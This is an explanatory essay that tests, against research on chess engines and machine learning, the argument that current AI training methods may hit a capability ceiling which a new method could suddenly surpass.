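# Whether a fixed learning method can reach new levels of capability: the chess analogy and the evidence

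## The argument, and the chess and machine learning it relies on

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions. Top human players train for most of their lives, yet the best engines play far better, with ratings several hundred points above the highest any human has held.

Some people who think about the future of AI suspect that machine learning may be similar. The methods companies now use to train AI systems might keep producing improvements but never reach certain capabilities, however long the training ran. A better method could then reach them, possibly in one jump. If so, someone who forecasts progress by extrapolating from steadily growing computing power would overestimate the old method and might have little warning before a better one arrived.

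### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A's expected score divided by B's equals 10^((Ra − Rb)/400), so every 400 rating points of difference multiplies the ratio by ten. A player rated 400 points lower should score one point for every ten the opponent scores, or about nine points in 100 games.

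In late 2023, Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* listed Elo ratings of 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and 3545 for Stockfish, the top engine. Under the Elo formula, that 706-point gap gives Carlsen an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(706/400)), or about 0.017 points per game and 1.7 points in 100 games. Three draws and 97 losses would give him 1.5.

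The gap between the two ratings has since widened. Carlsen still leads the human list, but ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts him at 2804 in December 2026, his lowest rating since November 2010, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura only 12 points behind. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026), a rating list that volunteers compile from games between engines, had Stockfish 18 at 3612 in February. At those ratings, Carlsen would be expected to score a little under one point in 100 games against Stockfish. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the highest human rating on record as 2882, which Carlsen reached in May 2014. At that rating, he would be expected to score about 1.5 points.

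All of these predictions call for caution because human and engine ratings come from separate pools. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so if a group of players meet only each other, adding 300 points to every rating in the group would not change any prediction within it. Ratings from two groups are comparable only to the extent that the groups play each other, and top humans and top engines rarely do so on level terms. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* states that engine ratings are based purely on games between computers.

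The choice of rating list matters too. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reported another group's ratings for the same Stockfish 18: 4093 in Fischer random chess (a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row) and 3829 in a different variant. Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, pointed out that the CCRL and CEGT lists roughly agree around 3500 but differ by perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines at the level of strong amateurs, so shifting one list by a constant would not make them match. Kaufman attributed the difference to the software that each group uses to turn results into ratings. An error of a couple of hundred points in the 700- or 800-point gap between Carlsen and Stockfish would therefore not be surprising.

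Chess programs are clearly stronger than the best human players, though. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, would match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds against two hours. Stockfish has had eight major releases since then. The developers measured the latest, version 19, released in September 2026, at up to 44 points above version 18.

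### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine looks ahead through possible sequences of moves (search) and gives the position at the end of each sequence a number for how good it is (evaluation).

The journalist behind Understanding AI describes how he and two fellow students wrote a simple chess engine in 2001 that checkmated their professor. It listed every possible four-move sequence and scored the final positions by counting pieces, with values such as nine points for a queen and five for a rook. Then it worked backwards, assuming that White would always pick the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest.

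A small example shows how working backwards picks a move. Suppose White can play move A or move B, and a positive score favours White. After A, Black has two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and −1. After B, Black's two replies lead to 0 and +2. Black will choose −1 after A and 0 after B, so White should play B, even though only A could lead to +3. An engine that has already found B to be worth 0 can drop A as soon as it sees the reply worth −1, because Black's other replies cannot raise A's value. Programmers call this alpha–beta pruning, and Stockfish's search builds on it.

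Savings of this kind are essential because the number of sequences grows so fast. A typical position offers around 35 legal moves, which makes about 1.5 million sequences of four moves (two by each side) and more than two trillion of eight. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second. At that speed, the four-move sequences would take three milliseconds and the eight-move ones an hour and a quarter, and every further move would multiply the time by 35. Modern engines therefore cut off most branches early and follow the likely lines much deeper, in some cases dozens of moves ahead.

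Evaluation has changed more than search has. For a long time Stockfish scored positions with handwritten rules, a much more elaborate version of counting pieces. Stockfish 12 introduced a small neural network to score positions. For version 19, its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, using scores from a network belonging to Leela, a rival engine. A modern engine therefore combines a learned evaluation with a search procedure that people designed, and runs both faster than any brain could.

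### How AI systems learn

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training means repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how far its output is from what the trainers want, and changing the weights slightly to reduce the error. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run the system.

In this argument, a learning method means the rule by which a system changes with experience, together with the kind of model, data and feedback it uses. Training for twice as long or on twice as many chips does not change the method, but replacing human games with games the program plays against itself does, even if the network stays the same.

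The language models behind today's chatbots begin with pretraining, which produces a base model by training it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to predict or copy what a teacher does. Here the teachers are the people who wrote the text. The Maia chess networks, mentioned in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, are another example. Researchers trained each network on games between humans of one rating, so that it would play the moves such people play.

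Reinforcement learning works without a teacher to copy. The system makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In a game, the system can play against itself, which is called self-play, and the results provide the scores.

Developers often combine imitation with reinforcement. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. The game was too complex to learn from scratch, so AlphaStar first imitated a large set of human games and then trained on 60,000 years' worth of self-play.

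Developers train large language models in a broadly similar way. After pretraining, they give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or programming tasks with tests, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the argument below, "present AI training" means pretraining followed by RLVR.

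Developers usually freeze a language model's weights when training ends, whereas a chess player's brain keeps changing with every game. The model can still use whatever is in its input, such as a manual or its own notes, and researchers call this in-context learning. Continual learning is the general term for learning that keeps adding knowledge and skill after the initial training.

### The four steps

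With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human players, however long they train, stop far below the best engines.
2. The limit lies in how humans learn and compute, and not in the number of hours they put in.
3. Present AI training may stand to some capabilities as human practice stands to engine-level chess.
4. So more of the same training would not reach those capabilities, while a new method might, perhaps suddenly.

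Step 1 is an observation about chess, and step 2 explains it. The explanation has two parts that are easy to confuse. A person's way of learning from games may stop producing improvement at some level. A person also cannot examine millions of positions a second, however well they have learned. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* emphasizes computing. It argues that chess is orderly enough for trillions of precisely organized computations to be useful, and that computers can carry them out.

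Step 3 introduces the analogy. Pretraining and reinforcement learning correspond to human practice, extra compute and data to extra hours at the board, and some capability that AI systems do not yet have to engine-level play. Because the step doesn't name that capability and uses the word "may", someone could accept it as a possibility without singling out a skill and believing that present training will never produce it. A version that dropped the "may" and named the skill would need more evidence.

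The conclusion in step 4 combines three claims: that present training has a limit, that a new method could get past it, and that this would happen suddenly. The first could be true without the others if no other method gets past the limit within a realistic budget. The first two could be true without the third if a new method started out worse than the old one and overtook it after years of work. For the change to be sudden, the new method would have to be well above the old limit almost as soon as anyone tried it at scale.

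These four steps are a reconstruction that combines ideas various people have published separately, mostly without the comparison between human players and engines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used chess to make a point close to the last step in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Understanding AI quotes. He wrote that people might have expected great chess to require abstract concepts and flexible strategic thinking, but a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough. He found it tempting to speculate that general reasoning, or some key ability involved in programming, might also be achieved with a surprisingly simple algorithm. This is the hopeful half of step 4, but it does not depend on the current method having a limit.

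Prominent researchers have asserted the other half of the argument. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, who said before he left Meta that the field would not get to human-level AI just by scaling language models. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and says the field has now returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". Some people in this camp blame the structure of the models, which they think can never represent the world as humans do, and others blame the way developers train them.

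Of the arguments that give a mechanism, the one in Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* is closest to steps 3 and 4. It concerns human continual learning, in which a person builds up a new body of concepts over weeks or months. If developers trained a language model to imitate someone learning this way, the person's brain would keep changing, but the model's weights would be frozen after training. The model would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only the temporary numbers it computes as it reads its input. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, however much text the model can take in at once. He thinks a program that kept retraining the weights might or might not work, but that the continual learning would then come from that program and not from imitation. In the terms used here, the program would be a different learning method.

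Understanding AI also predicts a plateau, but for a different reason from the one in step 3. The essay's author suspects that on many tasks AI systems will level off around human performance because they will have reached the frontier of what humans know. A student who gets to the edge of physics with 20 textbooks would not become superhuman by reading 200. On this account, going further takes new knowledge, which people get by building things and trying them out in the world, and a cleverer algorithm would not supply it. He thinks chess is a misleading guide for the same reason. Its rules are simple and fully known, so better algorithms and more computing power can always make an engine stronger, but most important work is not like that.

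## What it means for a capability to be out of reach of a method

Steps 3 and 4 depend on some capabilities being out of reach of present AI training. "Out of reach" can mean four different things, each with a different remedy.

### Four limits

In a representation limit, no setting of the model's weights would produce the skill. One example is a network whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. However many layers it has, its output for inputs x and y has the linear form ax + by + c. It cannot compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) always have the same sum as its outputs for (0,1) and (1,0), so it cannot give low values to the first pair and high values to the second. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that such networks keep their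 ability to learn new tasks, even though they can learn only linear representations.

In a training limit, suitable weights exist, but the training rule either never reaches them or does not stay at them. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train a simulated ant-like robot to move forwards. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing every episode, although the task had not changed. The network was able to represent better walking, because it had produced better walking earlier in training.

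A capability is beyond a method's budget limit when the method would eventually reach it, but only with more time, data or compute than anyone could provide. Perfect chess by exhaustive search is an example.

Some limits come from the test used to measure skill. A player who always beats the beginners at a club already scores the maximum of one point per game, so further improvement can't raise that score. Chess itself may also limit results. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, no player can do better than draw against a perfect opponent.

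A learning curve can flatten in any of these cases, so the curve alone is not enough to identify the cause. The same problem applies to the ceilings that researchers fit to reinforcement learning runs. Only some of these limits require a new learning method. A harder test would remove a test limit, and cheaper computing might overcome a budget limit.

### What unlimited time would allow

"However long the training ran" is a strong condition, because with unlimited time even crude methods become perfect.

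Exhaustive search plays perfect chess by working backwards. It first marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats this step until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. Programmers have done this for all positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

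The full game is far larger. A TalkChess forum thread, *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, gives an estimate of about 4.82 × 10^44 legal positions, with a margin of less than 1%. Of two million positions sampled at random from a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 candidates, a little over 5% were legal. A computer that handled 10^18 positions a second, two billion times faster than Stockfish 18 at its best, would still need about 1.5 × 10^19 years to visit each legal position once. That is roughly a billion times the age of the universe. A cleverer proof could skip many positions, as alpha–beta pruning does, but nobody has found a way to skip nearly enough.

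The computer scientist Marcus Hutter points out that unlimited computation would make optimal chess trivial but would not do the same for driving a car. Someone would first have to define good driving precisely enough for a program to search for it.

Theorists have also described methods that apply far beyond chess. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones. A simple version takes every program that could have produced the sequence so far and combines their predictions in a weighted vote. A program of length ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more, and any program that gets a bit wrong is dropped. Byrnes also appeals to Solomonoff induction in his argument about imitation learning.

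No computable pattern is out of reach of Solomonoff prediction. If a program generates the sequence, the method's predictions converge on the right answers. If the sequence is random but a program can compute its probabilities, the predictions converge on those probabilities. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* compares the method with a forecaster who knows the true source. The squared differences between their predictions, summed over the whole sequence, stay within a bound set by the length of the shortest program for that source.

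But no computer can run this method. Running it would require determining which programs will ever produce another bit, and no general procedure can do that. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no predictor a computer can run could do the same job. For any such predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing the next bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor never learns this sequence.

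Legg proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that this remains true with unlimited time, storage and data. He also shows that a predictor that can learn every sequence generated by programs of up to n bits must itself be at least roughly n bits long. So every fixed learning program has some limit on what it can learn. However, the proof constructs the unlearnable sequence to defeat one particular predictor, and it gives no reason to think that useful skills resemble such sequences.

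Approximating Solomonoff's method does not avoid the difficulty either. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be close to the ideal one on average but still make errors that, in the worst case, grow almost exponentially with the complexity of the source.

Levin's universal search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, applies to any problem whose answers a program can check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives each ℓ-bit program a share 2^−ℓ of the running time, and checks whatever they output. Suppose the best program for the problem, A, is ℓ(A) bits long and takes time T_A on its own. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the bound on the time universal search needs:

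T_U ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A

If A is 1,000 bits long, about the length of a sentence of plain text, the factor is around 10^301. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a related algorithm that is eventually at most about five times slower than the fastest provably correct one, but it requires a one-off search through possible proofs that would itself take impossibly long.

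In this setting, the benefit of learning is speed. Experience can make a useful program shorter to describe, for example by letting it reuse parts of earlier solutions, and each bit saved halves the factor. Achille and Soatto note that someone could prove a theorem by trying every possible proof, without studying any mathematics. They warn that very large AI systems could similarly score well by brute force while learning little that transfers to other problems.

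For tasks with checkable answers, then, there is already a method limited only by its budget. Step 3 is relevant to what AI developers can achieve only if it is about feasible budgets or about training rules that get stuck.

### Parity: an easy rule that gradient descent misses

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A learner sees random strings of n bits, each labeled with the parity of the bits at the same chosen positions, and has to work out which positions were chosen.

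The rule is easy to represent. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) builds the parity of all n bits from a tree of n − 1 copies of exclusive or. The rule is also easy to find with the right method. Each example gives one linear equation about which bits belong to the set, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and slightly more than n examples are usually enough to solve the equations. For 100 bits, solving them takes around a million elementary steps.

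Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, makes small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For parity, this direction contains almost no information about which parity is correct. There are 2^n possible parities of n bits, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. The gradient can correlate noticeably with only a few of them. For a typical parity, the part of the gradient that depends on the correct answer has a relative size of about 2^(−n/2). With 100 bits that is around 10^−15, which random noise easily swamps.

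*When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent with noisy or approximate gradients cannot do meaningfully better than guessing on the class of parities, unless the permitted gradient error is exponentially small or the number of steps is exponentially large. Because of the second exception, this is strictly a limit on what the method can learn within a given number of steps, but someone watching the training run would see no improvement in the model's error.

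The theorem guarantees only that each version of the algorithm fails on some parity, which leaves open whether a particular parity, such as that of all the bits, is hard. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that networks with one hidden layer, the simplest kind that can compute nonlinear rules, cannot learn any fixed parity on enough bits when training adds small random perturbations to gradient descent.

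However, changing the starting weights and the number of examples averaged at each step can remove this limit. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent can learn parities in a reasonable number of steps if it uses small enough batches of examples and starts from carefully constructed weights, which do not depend on which parity is the right one.

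Parity is a clear example of what step 4 describes. One method makes no visible progress, and another solves the problem almost immediately. But the successful method is narrow, because its designer already knows that the answer is a parity, and even a small share of wrong answers in the examples would make it fail.

### Networks that stop learning

Loss of plasticity means a network gradually becomes worse at learning new things. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses skills it already had.

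Dohare and colleagues tested this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They drew pairs from 1,000 classes of objects to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The later tasks were no harder on average than the early ones, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

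On early tasks the networks got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th task they did only slightly better than a simple linear network, or worse, depending on the size of the training steps. The same pattern appeared across many network designs and settings.

A second experiment trained a network on a dataset with 100 classes, adding five at a time. At first the network benefited from its earlier training. After 40 classes it began to fall behind networks trained from scratch on the same pictures, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Many of its units had become inactive or nearly identical to one another.

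A new algorithm, continual backpropagation, fixed the problem with a small change to ordinary training. It occasionally resets a few of the least-used units to random starting values. In the 100-class experiment, resetting roughly one unit in the last layer every 200 updates eliminated the loss of plasticity. In the ImageNet experiment, an existing technique that penalizes large weights was enough to keep the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks.

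Those networks were small by current standards. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (weights), not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages, one after another, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) for each, and then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, to see how quickly it learned.

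Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The smallest two got worse right after the first cycle, and an 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to the point at which the decline began:

T = 1.3 × 10^−5 · P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that the decline would begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages from the start, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

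This is weaker evidence than the ImageNet results. The effect was small enough for differences between languages to obscure it, and the seven-billion figure is an extrapolation to a model 22 times larger than any trained in the experiments. Learning a new language more slowly is also very different from being unable to learn it. Still, the experiments show that a training rule can become less effective as training continues, and that using a larger model may only delay this.

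### The claim that human-like cognition is intractable to learn

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue for a much more sweeping limit. They claim to prove that building human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. Roughly, this means that the resources required grow so fast with the complexity of the problem that realistic cases are infeasible.

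"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample pairs of situations and human behaviours. She has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that picks a behaviour a human might show in a given situation. The program has to succeed only slightly more often than chance, and she needs only a small probability of finding one. She knows that a suitable program exists.

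The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has samples from an unknown source and knows that either a short, efficient program predicts the source perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that this problem is intractable.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could run it on samples from the unknown source and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, she would know that a perfect program exists. If repeated attempts failed, she could be almost certain that none does. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem, so she cannot have such a method.

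van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They expect systems that look human-like to fail under more rigorous testing.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof starts with an engineer who has samples of human behaviour, but then requires her method to work on samples from any source that a computer can efficiently simulate. Human behaviour is only one such source, and it is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

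He adds that the same reasoning would imply that no system can learn to classify ImageNet pictures, which neural networks do well, or even to tell dark pictures from light ones. Learning methods succeed on such tasks because they have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it in particular is hard to learn.

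Guerzhoy also considers the possible defence that, because people can follow algorithms, human behaviour perhaps includes examples of every hard computation. He replies that human working memory is small and that people usually write down intermediate steps, which could make the learning problem easier. He does not claim to have shown that human-level AI is feasible.

His main objection succeeds because nobody has proved that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn. A proof that some behaviour is hard would not be enough, just as a theorem that some parity is hard did not establish that the parity of all the bits is hard. Shoshani and Shamir needed a separate proof for fixed parities.

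Even a repaired theorem would not support the chess argument. It would apply to every possible way of learning from human data, so it would also rule out the new learning method hoped for in step 4.

### What "qualitatively new" can mean

People who expect a jump often say that a better method would bring qualitatively new abilities. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, from quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He explains quality superintelligence by comparing humans with other animals. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster presumably still couldn't do physics, and some minds might be smarter than humans in the way that humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

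The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no such further step exists. He calls humans universal explainers, meaning they can create explanations of anything that can be explained. He thinks all universal explainers have the same reach and differ only in speed and memory, which people can extend with computers and writing. He models this idea on the universal computer, which, given enough time and storage, can run any program that another computer can run.

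Deutsch agrees that humans differ in kind from other animals, but he and Bostrom disagree about whether anything could differ from humans in the same way. Nobody has a test that would settle this, partly because Deutsch's claim is about what minds could do with unlimited time and memory.

Such a claim implies little about practice, as chess shows. A person with pen and paper could carry out Stockfish's calculations. At one position a minute, without sleep, they would need about 950 years to get through one second of its fastest search, and scoring a position by hand would take much longer than a minute. On Deutsch's account, the engine has no capability that is out of the person's reach, though the person would still lose every serious game.

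For forecasting AI, it therefore makes more sense to define "qualitatively new" relative to the resources available. A capability is new in this sense if one method can achieve it with a feasible amount of resources and the older method cannot. Learning the parity of 100 bits qualifies, and so would Stockfish's level of chess if no amount of training could get a human there. This definition leaves open whether Bostrom or Deutsch is right about minds in general.

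### When a method stops being the same method

Any claim about what a learning method can never do also depends on what counts as the same method. If every small adjustment makes a new method, step 4 is almost trivially true, because developers adjust their training all the time. If a method is new only when it abandons neural networks, much of the progress that people credit to new methods would belong to the old one.

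A limit on one model is not necessarily a limit on the method that produced it, since the method may be able to produce a larger model. Legg proves that every fixed predictor has a limit, but also that for every level of complexity there is a larger predictor that can handle it. Van Rooij and colleagues likewise allow their engineer to buy more memory and replace K with a larger K′.

One workable approach is to treat a method as a recipe that someone could write down in advance. For any budget, the recipe specifies how large to make the model, what kind of data to collect and how much, how to change the weights, and how much computation to use when the system runs. The method's ceiling is the level its performance approaches as the budget grows.

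Under this criterion, making a model of the same design larger or training it on more data of the same kind does not change the method. Search is harder to classify. If the recipe already includes a search before each move, searching for longer uses more compute but leaves the recipe the same. Adding search to a system that had none changes the recipe, but if the weights are still updated by the same rule, the learning method stays the same, because the search only changes how the system uses what it learned. If the search results then become training data, the learning method changes too.

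Continual backpropagation also counts as a new method because it changes the rule for updating weights, although it only adds the resetting of an occasional unit. The criterion does not depend on how hard a new method is to find, so a ceiling may remain until someone has a major new idea, or it may disappear after a minor repair that developers would make as soon as they noticed the problem.

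## What the gap between human players and engines shows

Step 1 of the argument is that human players stop improving far below the level of the best engines, however long they train. Nobody can train for 200 years, so the evidence has to come from shorter periods. This evidence covers how practice and age affect a player's strength, and how much players have gained from longer thinking time and better teachers.

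### Practice

*Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) reviews studies of how practice relates to skill. In one study, 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club estimated the hours they had spent studying alone and practising in groups. The correlation between hours and rating was 0.42, so practice accounted for about 18% (0.42 squared) of the variation in ratings. The hours players needed to reach master level ranged from 3,016 to 23,608.

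Across six chess studies, the average correlation between practice and skill was 0.49. After correcting for measurement error, Hambrick and colleagues concluded that practice explained 34% of the variation in chess skill. Researchers who give practice a larger role dispute such estimates. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* cites an analysis in which practice-related variables explained over half of the variation in players' peak ratings.

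This dispute matters less for step 1 than it might seem, because these figures all compare different players, while step 1 is about what more practice would do for a single player who is already very good. As Hambrick and colleagues point out, practice could improve everyone who does it even if the people who practise most were no better than the rest.

Learning curves are more relevant evidence. *Playing off the curve* discusses the average progress of players on the list of FIDE, the International Chess Federation. They started at about 2200 and rose above 2500, gaining less and less over time. The data roughly fit a curve on which players close a constant share, here around 20%, of the remaining distance to some final level in each period. A player with 300 points left to gain would gain 60 points in the first period, 48 in the second and 38 in the third, and would never gain more than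 300 in total.

However, that formula assumes a ceiling, so a good fit is only weak evidence that one exists. The curve is also an average over many players, and it leaves out their early progress because FIDE's entry threshold is high.

### Age

*Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run* (2020) measured chess players' strength at different ages without relying on ratings. The researchers compared more than 1.6 million moves from professional games between 1890 and 2014 with the moves an engine recommended. According to a summary by Scimex, a science news site, performance rose sharply until the early 20s, peaked at around 35 and declined slightly after 45.

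Professional players spend thousands of hours playing and studying in their 20s and 30s but gain little strength. This is probably the best direct evidence for step 1, but it has two possible explanations. Further learning may no longer produce gains, or players may keep learning while ageing offsets about as much as they gain. In the second case, a player who did not age might keep improving for much longer.

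*Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run* also found that the profession as a whole kept improving over those 125 years, with the largest gains among players under 20 and the fastest improvement in the 1990s. It attributes changes in the age pattern to greater experience, possibly because computers made training easier. Each generation could start from what earlier ones had worked out, even though individual players levelled off.

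### The best players since 2014

The highest human rating rose by about 160 points, from Garry Kasparov's 2720 in 1985 to Carlsen's 2882 in May 2014, which is still the record. It has since fallen by 78 points, with Carlsen now at 2804. ChessBase reports that he lost almost 20 of those points at a single event in Budapest.

Ratings only compare players with one another, so they can stay flat even if players improve. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, studied what happened after much better engines became freely available in the autumn of 2020. By the end of 2021, the share of draws in classical chess had risen by about four percentage points, while the distribution of ratings had changed little. Ben-Moshe and Genesove think players at all levels adopted the new engines and lower-rated players gained the most.

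*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) used Stockfish to score the quality of over 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021, taken from the games of each year's top 20 players, top 20 under the age of 20 and top 20 over 65. The best players' moves began to improve in the mid-1990s and levelled off in the early 2010s. From 1995 to 2010, the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice rose by only around 2%. An earlier study of only world champions and their opponents had found a rise of over 8%.

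The neural-network engines of the late 2010s produced no visible improvement among the top 20 players. The players' moves got worse in 2020 and 2021, which Bilalić and colleagues think may be due to faster games or to playing from home during the pandemic. Carlsen said the influence of AlphaZero, the chess program that DeepMind trained by self-play, had made him a very different player. But the quality of his moves had peaked in 2012 and 2013, several years before AlphaZero existed.

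Part of this plateau could come from how accuracy was measured. On the scale that Bilalić and colleagues used, 100% means that a player always chose the move the engine ranked first, and some top players have averaged 97% over a whole year. That leaves only three percentage points for the gap between them and an opponent rated 700 points higher, so a player could get much closer to Stockfish's level while barely raising their score.

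### More time to think

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied chess positions with at most six pieces, for which exhaustive search has established the result of perfect play. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. To study the effect of time, they used online games in which each player had three minutes for all their moves.

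Players blundered far more often when their clocks had almost run out, but when they had more than about ten seconds left, extra time made little difference. Stronger players benefited more from extra time than weaker ones did.

The position affected the blunder rate most. Anderson and colleagues measured a position's danger by the share of legal moves that were blunders. Raising that share by 20 percentage points affected the blunder rate more than a 600-point difference in rating did. When 90% of the legal moves were blunders, players rated 2700 blundered more often than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

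These findings concern seconds, in positions with very few pieces. They do not tell us what a strong player could do with a week.

Correspondence chess comes closer to that. The players send each other their moves by post or online and have days to think about each one. They can try out continuations on a board, consult books and write down their analysis, so they have to remember much less. Before engines, this was human chess with about as much thinking time as anyone could want. However, correspondence players had their own rating pool, so their ratings do not show how many points the extra time added. Scoring their old games with a modern engine, as Bilalić and colleagues did for tournament games, would be a better test.

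Today the main international correspondence federation allows players to use engines, so its games no longer measure human thinking. A related study, *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023), compared the same players in ordinary tournaments, tournaments where people played with an engine's help, and tournaments between engines. It found that using AI made the players' traditional chess abilities obsolete.

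In a popular thought experiment, all the world's grandmasters work together against AlphaZero and choose one move a day. One writer would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the grandmasters won one.

Nobody has tried this, and the bet also gives no credit for draws. If the grandmasters drew nine games out of ten and lost the tenth, they would score 0.45 points per game, which under the Elo formula puts them only about 35 points behind AlphaZero. If they lost every game, the gap would be enormous. They would lose the bet either way, but the two results have very different implications for how far extra time and extra people can take human chess.

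### Better teachers

Chess players who practise against engines have already had something like a change of learning method. Their brains are the same, but engines give them different data and feedback than human opponents do.

*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compares chess players in Western Europe, where chess computers went on sale in 1977, with players in the Soviet Union, where they arrived only after 1989. The data cover 1.6 million tournament games by more than 50,000 players. Western players improved after 1977, and Soviet players caught up somewhat after 1989. Early chess computers were more useful opponents for someone playing White, and players improved more with White than with Black, which makes it more likely that the computers caused the improvement.

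Only players who were weaker than the computers of their time benefited from training with them, so the best players had little to gain until engines caught up with them around the early 2000s. The computers also made fewer careless mistakes than people do, and players who trained with them became worse at exploiting such mistakes by human opponents.

Young players seem to have gained the most. Bilalić and colleagues found a sudden improvement among the top juniors around 1999, when home computers, strong engines and online game collections were spreading, but their data cannot separate these causes. The record for the youngest grandmaster fell from 15 years and 6 months in 1958 to 12 years and 4 months by 2024. The evidence that young players reach a high level sooner is much stronger than the evidence that they reach a higher level.

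Go players had more to learn, because Go programs were far weaker than professionals until they began using neural networks. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examined 749,190 moves by professionals from before and after the release of a superhuman program. The moves became significantly better, especially early in the game. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. At the time, the best human was rated almost 4000 and the strongest program above 5000.

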